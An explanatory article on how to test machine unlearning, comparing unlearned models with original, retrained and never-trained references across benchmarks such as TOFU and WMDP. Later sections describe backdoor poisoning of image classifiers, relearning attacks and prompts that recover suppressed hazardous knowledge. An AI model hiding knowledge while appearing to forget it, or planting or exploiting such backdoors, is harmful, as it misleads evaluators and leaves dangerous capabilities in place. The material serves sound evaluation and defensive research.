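# Choosing what to compare against when testing whether a model still knows something

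## Why a test of remaining knowledge needs a reference model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that some of its training data, or something it learned from that data, no longer affects its output. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget chosen data completely and quickly. Developers cannot delete a record from a model like a row from a table, because training spreads the effect of each example across the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Instead, they adjust the weights by further training or direct editing, and then someone has to measure whether this worked.

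Privacy law was the earliest motive for removing data from trained models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, interprets that right as covering both the training records and their influence on the trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) holds that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. Guidance from the French regulator CNIL, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), therefore applies erasure rights to models that are not anonymous. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy, but accepts that a developer may refuse a public figure's request when retraining a large language model would cost too much. That cost is the main reason for seeking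 alternatives to retraining.

Copyright is another motive. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, and part of the dispute is whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on this point in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA (CMS, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*). The ruling was not yet final when The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* appeared, and a British court had recently ruled the other way. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges compared the lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts and found that enough to establish memorisation. That is reasonable for a whole chorus, which no model produces by luck, but a model can guess a birthplace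 or the answer to a multiple-choice question.

Developers also try to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Here the target is usually an ability, and often nobody can list the documents the model learned it from.

### What a score leaves open

The simplest check after a removal is to ask the model questions about the target and count the right answers. A low count may mean that the knowledge is gone, or it may mean that the knowledge is suppressed, so that the model no longer shows it but someone with access to the weights could still recover it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*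 (2026), some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to pick a letter from A to D. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the answers instead. On most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before the removal, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a similar gap, which appeared when researchers changed the questions and prompted strategically.

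A score well above zero is just as hard to interpret. CNIL points out that a model may produce a correct statement about a person from correlations in other people's data, without memorising anything about that person. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, add that a model retrained without the deleted data may still give partly correct answers, while refusing every question can lower a model's score towards zero and make it look better. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) makes the same point about models that judge from video whether a person is engaged: an update can easily ruin the predictions on the deleted people without making the model any more like one that was never trained on their clips.

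A fixed pass mark does not solve the problem either. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang, 2026) tested fixed pass marks on 45 combinations of model and random seed from five open model families, using invented facts. To pass in full, a model had to keep the facts it was supposed to keep and pass a test that involved reacquiring facts. Models retrained without the forgotten facts, which are correct by construction, did so in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the models from before the removal, which still held all the facts to be kept, missed the mark for keeping them in 41 cases. The pass marks did not fit the difficulty of the task, and only the comparison with models of known history revealed this.

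### The data and the reference models

The *original model* is trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set $R$ is the rest. The *unlearned model*, the one under test, is the original model after the removal procedure. A tester can compare it with the original model, which shows how much the procedure changed, or with either of two models that lack something the original had.

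The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on $R$ alone, using the original recipe. It is the model the developer would have had if the forget set had never been in the training data, and it may still know a great deal about the target. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that learns to recognise shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the retain set has plenty of other circles but few other stars. The retrained classifier therefore still recognises the two deleted circles but fails on the deleted star. Similarly, a model retrained without a newspaper's articles about a factory accident can still know about the accident if an encyclopedia entry remains in $R$.

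The *never-trained model* was trained on no source of the target knowledge, in either $F$ or $R$. Developers can make one by filtering the subject out of the data before training. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), studies such filtering as a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download. A never-trained model doesn't have to share the original model's training recipe, which makes one easier to find. But if it is also smaller or had less training, some of the difference in scores will come from that rather than from the missing subject.

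In a laboratory experiment, the retrained model and the never-trained model can be the same. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, invented 156 people and gave each a birthplace from a list of twelve cities. Kaleem put 48 of them in the forget set and taught the model another 60 that it was meant to remember. Because these people do not exist, a model trained without the records about those 48 had no other source for their birthplaces. Real facts appear in many places, so a model retrained without the listed records can still learn them from other text, which makes it different from a never-trained model. Deleting listed records and removing a body of knowledge are separate goals with separate formal definitions, and a tester who picks the wrong reference measures success at the wrong task.

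### One score read against several references

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, and the unlearned model answers 38% of a set of four-choice questions on that subject correctly. All the numbers here are invented.

The unlearned model scores 38%. That is 13 points above chance level, the 25% that blind guessing would give, so a cautious reader would conclude that some of the knowledge survived. It is also 32 points below the original model's 70%, a large drop, but this comparison doesn't show how low the score should have fallen. A model never trained on the subject scores 37%, since it can still rule out an absurd option, notice that one answer fits the grammar of the question better, or reason from general science. The unlearned model is only 1 point above that reference.

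The change of zero point matters a good deal if someone wants to state what share of the knowledge remains:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\text{unlearned score} - \text{zero point}}{\text{original score} - \text{zero point}}$$

The share is 13/45, or about 29%, if the zero point is chance, and 1/33, or about 3%, if it is the never-trained model. Kaleem uses the second kind of scale, with a never-taught model at 0 and a model known to hold the facts at 1. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 38% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the one-point difference from the never-trained model could easily be luck.

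Comparing against chance is also misleading when the score is low. If the model had scored 26%, a reader who knew only the chance level would think the removal had worked very well. But a model ignorant of the subject scores 37%, so one that scores 26% is missing questions it would get right if it were merely ignorant. This is called over-forgetting, and it means the procedure either damaged the model more widely or taught it to avoid correct answers. If the model is avoiding correct answers, the avoidance reveals what the developer tried to remove.

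A retrained model could score almost anywhere between 37% and 70%, depending on how much of the subject the retain set still teaches. If it scored 60%, an unlearned model at 38% would be a poor imitation of deletion, though someone worried about weapons might welcome the result. Matching the never-trained model's score does not rule out suppression, because a model that holds the answers but fails to use them can also score 38%.

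### A reference is a spread of models

So far we have simplified by giving each reference a single score. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. Shrishak adds that large training runs split the work among processors that are not exactly synchronized. Running the same recipe twice on the same data therefore produces two different models. So "the retrained model" means all the models that retraining could have produced, and the scores of a sample of them form the reference distribution.

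In the example, five never-trained models with different random seeds might score 34%, 36%, 37%, 38% and 40%. The unlearned model's 38% is within that range. If the five had all scored between 36.8% and 37.2%, 38% would be above all of them, and the tester would have reason to look for residual knowledge, meaning whatever the model holds about the target beyond what the reference holds. The average is 37% in both cases, so a tester who looked only at the average could not tell them apart. How many models a tester needs depends on the measure and the budget.

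Several research groups account for this variation between retrained models in their tests. *AI Engram* (2026) scores how closely an unlearned image classifier resembles a retrained one, where 1.0 is a perfect match. Classifiers retrained with different seeds score below 1.0 against each other, so the paper treats their agreement as the realistic ceiling. *RULER* (2026) applies its measure to every pair among ten retrained models on each of ten datasets. The 450 values centre roughly on zero, as expected when neither model in a pair has undergone unlearning.

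*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) measures how much a model changes without any deletion. One of its controls repeats the original fine-tuning on the same records with fresh randomness. Another gives the model a routine update on 200 new records. If an unlearned model has changed no more than these controls, the change is weak evidence that the procedure did anything specific to the forget set.

### The counterfactual memorization score

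The idea of comparing models that had an example with models that did not is older than most work on language-model unlearning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used it to define what it means for a training procedure to memorise a label. Let $A$ be the procedure, $S$ the dataset, and $(x_i, y_i)$ one example with its label. The score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

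where $h$ is a model that comes out of training and $S \setminus i$ is the dataset without example $i$. In words, it is the probability of the recorded answer with the example in training, minus the probability without it. Both probabilities run over the randomness of training, so the definition already treats the reference as a distribution.

Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". If 95 of 100 models trained with the photograph answer "chair", and only 2 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.93. Feldman, who suggests a threshold such as 0.5, would call that label memorised. If an ordinary cat photograph labelled "cat" is classified correctly by 99 of 100 models trained with it and 97 of 100 trained without it, the score is 0.02. Perfectly erasing the ordinary photograph would change almost nothing, so a tester who expected the unlearned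 model to stop recognising that cat would be asking for the model to be damaged. The second term of the formula is the retrained model's success rate when the forget set contains one example.

Computing the score exactly requires separate training runs for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, developed an estimate that needs fewer runs. According to *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), they leave out 30% of the data in each run and average over many runs, so that each run serves as a "without" case for many examples. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends the definition to text by replacing the correct label with any measure of performance on a document.

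If the data contains two nearly identical examples, the model can still learn the answer from one when the other is removed, so both get a low score even if the model has memorised them. *Random Label Prediction Heads* argues from this that the score measures generalisation, meaning whether the rest of the data is enough to predict the example. In unlearning, a low score for one document containing someone's home address therefore does not show that the model lacks the address, because a second document may contain it too.

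### Three things to measure

Right answers are only one thing a tester can compare, and the choice of reference affects the more searching measures as well.

Output distance measures how much two models' responses to the same inputs differ. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The tester can compare whole sets of logits or probabilities, or only the probability of the correct answer, as Kaleem does with the invented people's birthplaces. A large distance from the original model shows that the procedure changed something, but to show that the listed data are gone, the tester needs a small distance from the retrained model.

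Probe accuracy measures how well a fact can be read from a model's internal state. As a model processes a sentence, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from those numbers. Kaleem's probe predicts a person's birth city from the model's internal state at the last word of a prompt. The study scores each person only with probes that were not trained on prompts about that person, because otherwise a probe could memorize the pairs of names and cities. Random guessing among twelve cities would be right about 8% of the time. With real people, a probe may do better than that even on a model that was never trained on information about them, since a surname can hint at a country, so probe accuracy needs a reference too.

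Relearning speed is how fast and how far the knowledge comes back when the tester trains the unlearned model a little more. Suppressed knowledge should take less training to bring back than new knowledge takes to learn. But any working model can learn facts from a lesson that contains them, so Kaleem trains on half of the forgotten people and measures the gain on the other half, whose birthplaces the lesson leaves out. A control run uses the same kind of lesson about people absent from all earlier training, which shows how much of the gain comes from practice with the question format alone.

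## Deciding what is claimed to be gone: listed data, a body of knowledge, or the ability to cause harm

A developer who says that a model has forgotten something may mean that certain records no longer affect it, that it no longer knows a subject, or that it can no longer help someone do harm. A tester needs to know which of these the developer means before choosing a reference, because one claim can be true of a model while another is false. For example, the retrained model is no longer affected by the records left out of its training, but it still knows about the factory accident from an encyclopedia.

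### Without the list, or without the whole subject

Triantafillou and colleagues give separate names to two of these goals. *Untraining* reverses only the effect of training on the forget set $F$. *Unlearning*, in their narrow sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples in $F$ represent.

For untraining they take over a definition that earlier papers had used for all unlearning. Let $A$ again be the training procedure, and $U$ the removal procedure, which starts from the original model $A(D)$. For every set $O$ of possible models,

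$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F,D) \in O] + \delta$$

and the inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, retraining and removal produce nearly the same spread of models. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, for instance, no kind of model can be more than about 10.5% likelier to come out of one procedure than the other.

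Let $F^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in the training data $D$ that capture the behaviour to be unlearned. The forget set $F$ may be only a sample of these. The unlearned model must be indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus F^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any of the examples in $F^{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues call this definition a sketch and leave open how to measure the closeness of the two models.

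The two goals coincide when $F$ contains every example of the behaviour, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose the training data include 2,000 documents about a toxin and the developer lists 40 typical ones. Retraining without those 40 still uses the other 1,960, so the retrained model probably knows the subject about as well as before. The best way to untrain the 40 documents may be to leave the model unchanged, while unlearning the toxin would require a large change.

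How much untraining changes a model depends on the removed examples' memorization scores and their *cross-influence*, which is their effect on the model's answers to other examples. If both are low, untraining has little effect. If the model memorized the examples but learned little else from them, it will fail only on those examples. If their cross-influence is also high, it will get worse on other examples too.

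The choice of goal also rules out some tests. A membership inference attack tests whether a given example was in the training data. A model could pass this test on all 40 listed documents and still retain knowledge of the toxin from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider the test unsuitable when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge.

Finding $F^{\text{full}}$ is hard for any real subject. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than anyone wanted. The paper also describes CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse on request even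 though its training data showed the character only in personal photographs. Whether a model counts as never trained on a subject therefore depends on where someone drew the subject's boundary, and a tester should report that boundary along with the score. Some abilities have no sensible boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which an image model could learn from almost any picture, and they leave such abilities outside their definition.

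### Which goal deserves the name

Yoon and colleagues, in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model close to one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They would call other interventions suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on what the developer did. Triantafillou and colleagues use a different term, "untraining", for the goal that Yoon and colleagues call unlearning.

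One argument for using a forget set is that it gives a fixed target, whereas "forget this fact" depends on a policy. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? The training data doesn't determine the answer, so someone has to decide.

The rest of the argument concerns *derived capabilities*, which are skills that a model gained from the forget set and can use well beyond its examples. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and now has to remove them. A model that refuses to answer those problems would pass a simple test, but if the solutions made it better at mathematics in general, the developer still benefits from the data.

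To check this, a tester needs new problems and a retrained model. In an invented example, the original model solves 60% of the new problems and a model retrained without the solutions solves 45%. An unlearned model should then solve about 45%. If it solves 60%, it has kept the benefit of the solutions, and if it solves 20%, it has lost skill that the retained data alone would have given it. Developers may dislike this standard, since they usually want to keep a model's mathematical ability. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method designed to preserve a skill that came from the forget set isn't unlearning, even if it is useful.

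People who work on safety have a good reason to want the ability to cause harm removed, because an attacker gains as much from instructions that a model learned from an encyclopedia as from the same instructions in a deleted manual. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal as a model that cannot show the unwanted behaviour even under attempts to extract it, in unfamiliar situations, or after a small amount of further training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) accordingly takes as its gold standard an "oracle model", trained on the original data with the unwanted material perfectly filtered out.

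Even matching a model that was never trained on the subject may be too weak a standard. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) ranks the possible targets by difficulty. Specific training examples are the easiest to remove, followed by knowledge spread over many documents, then knowledge whose danger depends on the context, and finally capabilities that arise from combining basic skills. A model might put together a security exploit from ordinary programming concepts, or a synthesis route from harmless chemistry. If a never-trained model can do that, an unlearned model that matches it perfectly is still dangerous. A claim about harm therefore needs a limit on what the model can do, set without reference to any other model. The never-trained model is still useful because it shows how much danger would remain if the subject were removed perfectly.

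Yoon and colleagues agree that refusing to disclose something is often enough, and object only to calling it by the same name as deletion. They answer the complaint that retraining a large model is too expensive by saying that a developer can use a proxy and say so, or make a different claim. They also think a correctly unlearned model should still answer if the retained data contain the same information. That rule is sensible for a deletion request, but alarming for a weapons recipe, because the model could still provide it.

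Much of the dispute is about vocabulary. If someone can list $F^{\text{full}}$ completely, it is just a larger forget set, and the stricter definition covers it. The disagreement becomes substantive when no such list exists, as is usually the case with dangerous skills.

### What four benchmarks can support

Many papers leave the claim vague, so readers have to infer it from the benchmark, a shared set of questions with a scoring rule. The choice of benchmark matters because a few dominate. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 31% of the 72 papers they surveyed from 2024 used TOFU or WMDP.

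In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained existing language models further on this data. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained model, which had the same further training without those authors, using a statistical test of how strongly each model favours true answers over false ones. In an early draft, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s, so Maini and colleagues fixed birthplaces, birth years and other attributes in advance. As with Kaleem's invented people, the profiles are meant to be the only source of the facts. In the terms above, $F$ equals $F^{\text{full}}$, so a good result supports a claim about both the listed records and knowledge of those authors. It is weaker evidence about real people. Yoon and colleagues add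 that several later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained model, and those results support only a claim about what the model discloses.

MUSE also has a retrained model but, according to Yoon and colleagues, uses it for only some of its scores. Its privacy test gives evidence about deletion because it compares how easily an attacker can detect the deleted data in the unlearned and retrained models. In its tests for memorised text and memorised knowledge, less overlap with the original answers counts as better, and there is no statistical comparison with the retrained model. A paper that reports success on MUSE should therefore specify which criteria were met.

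RWKU tests whether models can be made to forget 200 real celebrities. Its 13,131 questions include fill-in-the-blank items and adversarial prompts meant to draw the knowledge out. A good result shows that the model reveals less than the original did under fairly varied questioning. RWKU has no reference model retrained without text about the celebrities, so it can't show that the unlearned model resembles one that was never trained on it.

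WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers typically run the original model on the questions, apply the removal, and run the questions again. A fall in accuracy supports the claim that the model does worse on these questions. To show that it now does as badly as a model never trained on the material, a tester would need such a model for comparison. The WMDP paper warns that using this benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues nevertheless found several papers that relied on it exclusively.

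### A backdoor that survives retraining

Corrupted training data give the clearest example of a retrained model that is a bad one to match. In a *backdoor* attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white patch, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to images containing the trigger but otherwise behaves normally. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the chosen class.

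A defender who discovers the attack will usually find only some of the poisoned images. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that retraining without the known ones "ceases to be a gold standard", because the model learns the same trigger from the others. In their experiments, which usually corrupted 1% of the data, even finding 80% of the corrupted examples was not enough. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove a patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images known, so a method can remove the effect of images the defender hasn't found. But it failed completely when the corruption swapped labels between two classes.

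Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, take this further by looking inside the model. They poisoned 450 of 45,000 training images, using a patch, a faint layer of noise or a slight warping of the picture, and trained a standard image classifier. The defender knew 45 of the 450 and could either retrain from scratch without those 45 or edit a single layer. The edit removed the directions in the layer's internal numbers that best separated the 45 known images from clean ones. The defender chose between two layers using separate validation images. The attack success rates below are averages over five random seeds.

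| Trigger | Original model | Retrained without the 45 known images | After the one-layer edit | Retrained without all 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.6% | 94.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Blended noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Warp | 77.1% | 76.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |

A model retrained without the 45 known images has lost their influence, so it would be the right reference if the claim were only about those images. But the defender wants the backdoor gone, and judged against this reference, doing nothing about the patch would look best. The original model is 0.2 points from the retrained one, while the edited model is 93 points away, which would look like severe over-forgetting. In a related experiment on smaller images, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a model simple enough for exact deletion. It matched its own retrained version in all 96 tests, so it kept the backdoor whenever retraining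 did.

The suitable reference is a model trained without any of the 450 poisoned images. The edited model's attack success rate is close to the reference model's, especially for the patch. But the edit had hidden the backdoor without removing it, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they trained the models a little more on batches of 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones. The blended-noise trigger was back to 100% success after one step, compared with 1% in the reference model. The patch reached 98% after five steps, compared with 4%. The warp reached 66% after five steps and 91% after ten, compared with 8% and 49%.

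These figures need to be compared with the clean model's. The clean model learned the blended-noise trigger from scratch almost as readily, reaching 88% by the fifth step, so a tester who looked only at step five would have had little reason to think the edited model had retained anything.

Outside a laboratory, a defender has no list of all 450 poisoned images but can try to find more of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the 45 known images to rank the other training images by suspicion, discarded the top 675 and retrained. Attack success fell to 1.0% for the patch and 0.2% for the blended noise, both better than the edit. For the warp it was 17.1%, because the search had missed about a third of the hidden poisoned images. These experiments used image classifiers, not language models, but the same problem arises whenever a developer has a few examples of something unwanted and the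 training data contain many more.

The suitable reference for each kind of claim is as follows.

| Claim | Suitable reference | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These listed records no longer affect the model | Models retrained on the retain set | The model may know the same facts from other records |
| The model no longer knows this subject | Never-trained models, with a stated boundary for the subject | The model may hold hidden knowledge that the test did not reach |
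| A partly identified corruption no longer affects the model | Models trained without any of the corrupted data, known or unknown | The corruption may be hidden and return with further training |
| The model no longer discloses this when asked | The original model, given the same prompts | The knowledge may still be in the weights |
| The model cannot help someone cause this harm | A separately chosen limit on harmful performance, with never-trained models for comparison | The model may pass the limit under stronger attacks or more training than the tester tried |

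## Comparing with the original model: how much has changed

The original model is the easiest reference to get, because the developer already has it. Comparing scores before and after the removal measures how much the model has changed, but not whether the knowledge is absent.

### The drop in score

The simplest measure is the original score minus the unlearned score, in percentage points. Many papers then divide by the original score:

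$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score}}$$

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the relative drop because models start from different levels on different kinds of question. The paper tests whether a model still uses a forgotten fact when a question needs it only as a step, for example by asking on which continent someone held citizenship without naming the country. After one removal method, Llama-3.1-8B's relative drop was 59% on direct questions and 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together, but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. After another method, the drop was negative on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case, with the same model doing 55% better than the original.

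On multiple-choice questions, the relative drop understates how complete a removal is, because it reaches 100% only when accuracy falls to 0%, which is below chance level. If the original model scores 57% on four-choice questions, a model that only guesses would score about 25%, a relative drop of only 56%.

### The share of the gap that comes back

Testers often follow the removal with an attempt to bring the knowledge back, by prompting the model differently or training it a little more. They can then ask how much of the lost performance returned:

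$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{recovered score} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 70%, and the unlearned model scores 30%, rising to 50% after some extra training. The extra training has recovered 20 of the 40 lost points, or 50%. If chance moves the final score by one point in either direction, the share recovered stays between 47.5% and 52.5%.

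Suppose the removal hardly worked, and the unlearned model scores 68%. If it scores 69% after extra training, the share is again 1/2, or 50%. But a one-point chance difference in the score after extra training would move the share to 0% or 100%. If the unlearned model scores 70%, the share is undefined, and if it scores 71% and then rises to 72%, the share is −100%. A tester should report the gap next to the share, and leave out the share when the gap is no larger than the noise.

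The formula also works on a model's internal states. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how far removing knowledge had shifted those states along different directions, and what share of each shift a later round of training undid. Along the few directions in which the states vary most, the later training often undid more than 90% of the shift.

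### A model made to forget Harry Potter

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made an early and thorough comparison with an original model. It tested a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had made in 2023 by training the model on text with the Harry Potter content replaced by generic content. Eldan and Russinovich had measured success with a Familiarity score, for which the model continues a passage and GPT-4 grades how much the continuation reveals about the books. A name or detail unique to Harry Potter earns a full point, and something typical of stories about wizards earns 0.2. The unlearned model's average was 77% lower than the original's, at 0.09.

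Lynch and colleagues suspected that this score favored the removal method, because the training had taught the model to avoid the words that earn points. So they also asked trivia questions. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and on questions with two possible answers the difference between the models was much smaller than on Familiarity. They then trained probes on both models' internal states. The probes found the right answer equally well in both models when the wrong answer was easy to rule out, but did slightly worse on the unlearned model when it was harder.

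Other attempts at recovery did raise Familiarity. Prompts written to get around the model's training had a modest effect, as did showing it a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book. Training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books brought the unlearned model close to the original's starting score, but the original still scored higher after the same training.

The trivia results are strong evidence against complete removal. A model can rarely guess a character's name, so if it matches the original on short-answer questions, it must still have much of the knowledge. The two-choice questions and the probes are weaker evidence, because a model that was never trained on the books might also reject an implausible answer.

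Comparing only with the original model doesn't show what a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter would score. Such a model might get a few points on Familiarity just by continuing a story about a wizard, so 0.09 could be above or below its score. It would also learn names from training on 8,000 sentences of Harry Potter, so some of the gain after training may have been new learning.

### When damage looks like forgetting

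A removal can also take a model far from the original by breaking it, and a broken model looks like the most successful removal if you test only the target subject. If the model now answers questions on every subject at random, its score on the target will drop sharply. Further training on a few documents may restore little of that score, because the model can no longer learn from them.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare the unlearned model with the original on three kinds of text: text about the target, text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For each kind of text $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how sensitive the model's prediction error $L$ is to that weight, and then how far the whole pattern of sensitivities has shifted:

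$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 \qquad \text{shift}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta'$ the unlearned ones. If every kind of text shifts by less than 1.5%, the removal did practically nothing. The removal is called globally destructive if general text shifts by more than 1% and by at least three quarters as much as the more affected of the other two kinds of text. The shift shows where the model changed, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

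They applied 12 removal methods to four open models. For Llama-3.1-8B and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, they then trained 11 of the 12 unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set and tested them again. The table gives results for six of the methods, with target scores averaged over the two subjects and shares calculated from the published accuracies with the formula above. The original model scored 57.0% on the target questions and 65.7% on general knowledge.

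| Method | General knowledge after removal | Target after removal | Target after further training | Gain in points | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.7% | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 | 99% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 61.4% | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.2 | 98% |
| NPO | 62.9% | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 | 95% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 | 110% |
| ATU | 65.7% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 0.3 | gap too small |
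| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.0 | 0% |

For all four methods that changed the model without breaking it, the score returned almost exactly to the original model's, so the gains mostly reflect how far each method had lowered it. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal states on dangerous text, and its variant Adaptive-RMU gained the most points. DPO's smaller gain of 5.9 points doesn't show that it is much harder to reverse, because it had lowered the score by only 5.3. The half point by which it ended above the original could easily be luck.

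ATU and gradient ascent both gained almost nothing, but for opposite reasons. ATU had removed no knowledge that could come back. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, had left the model guessing on general knowledge as well. Without the general score, this damage would look like resistance.

Ataee and Triantafillou also report that models with a larger shift on the target text recovered more. Across the 11 models the rank correlation was 0.65 (p = 0.030), and across the eight that were not globally destructive the ordinary correlation was 0.76 (p = 0.028). This evidence is weaker than it looks because three of the eight had barely changed, so they had nothing to recover, and they account for much of the correlation. Among the other five, DPO had the largest shift and the smallest gain.

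A model can score well on general knowledge and still lose knowledge related to what it was meant to forget. Adaptive-RMU kept most of the model's general knowledge, but the model answered only 32 of 100 ordinary computer-security questions correctly, compared with about 80 for the models that had barely changed. Similarly, Lynch and colleagues found that the Harry Potter model had become less familiar with English mythology.

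Damage to a model can make removed knowledge easier or harder to recover. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, applied the same further training after each of 50 removal runs. Forgetting that came with some disruption of the retained data was usually reversible, while forgetting without disruption lasted. In their experiments, a disruption of as little as 0.1% could be enough to make the forgetting reversible. Slight damage may therefore go with easy recovery and severe damage with none, but some severely damaged models do regain target knowledge. In the TRIAGE experiments, gradient ascent left another model, Zephyr-7B, at 26% on general knowledge, yet it regained 16.5 points on the target.

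Sometimes the damage to retained abilities appears only during the recovery test. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), one unlearned model scored about 32.8 on knowledge it was supposed to keep, but about 8.7 after 50 steps of training on a small amount of the forgotten text. Testers therefore need to measure these abilities both before and after the test. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, includes this damage in its recovery score, which is low if the forgotten class returns but accuracy on the retained classes falls sharply. It also reports the retained accuracies separately, since a low score could mean either poor recovery or damage.

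### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Because gains depend on how much each model's score had dropped, some researchers now compare removal methods only at *matched operating points*. They choose versions of the unlearned models that score about the same on the target and have lost about the same amount of general performance, then apply the same recovery test to each.

Xiao and colleagues did this to check whether MCU, their addition to an existing removal method, makes cybersecurity knowledge harder to bring back. In their first comparison, the score of the model without MCU rose 17.0 points after further training, from 20.2% to 37.2%. The model with MCU gained only 5.7 points, but it started at 25.9%, so its gain was smaller partly because less knowledge had been removed.

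They then saved both models after every pass through the forget set and ran the recovery test on each saved version. This let them pick a pair with nearly equal target scores and nearly equal error on Wikipedia text. The version without MCU rose from 23.6% to 38.9%, and the version with it rose from 23.9% to 32.6%. MCU still helped, but the difference in gains shrank from 11.3 points to 6.6. The original model scored 57.6%, so the version without MCU recovered 45% of what it had lost, and the version with it recovered 26%. These scores come from questions on facts that the further training had left out.

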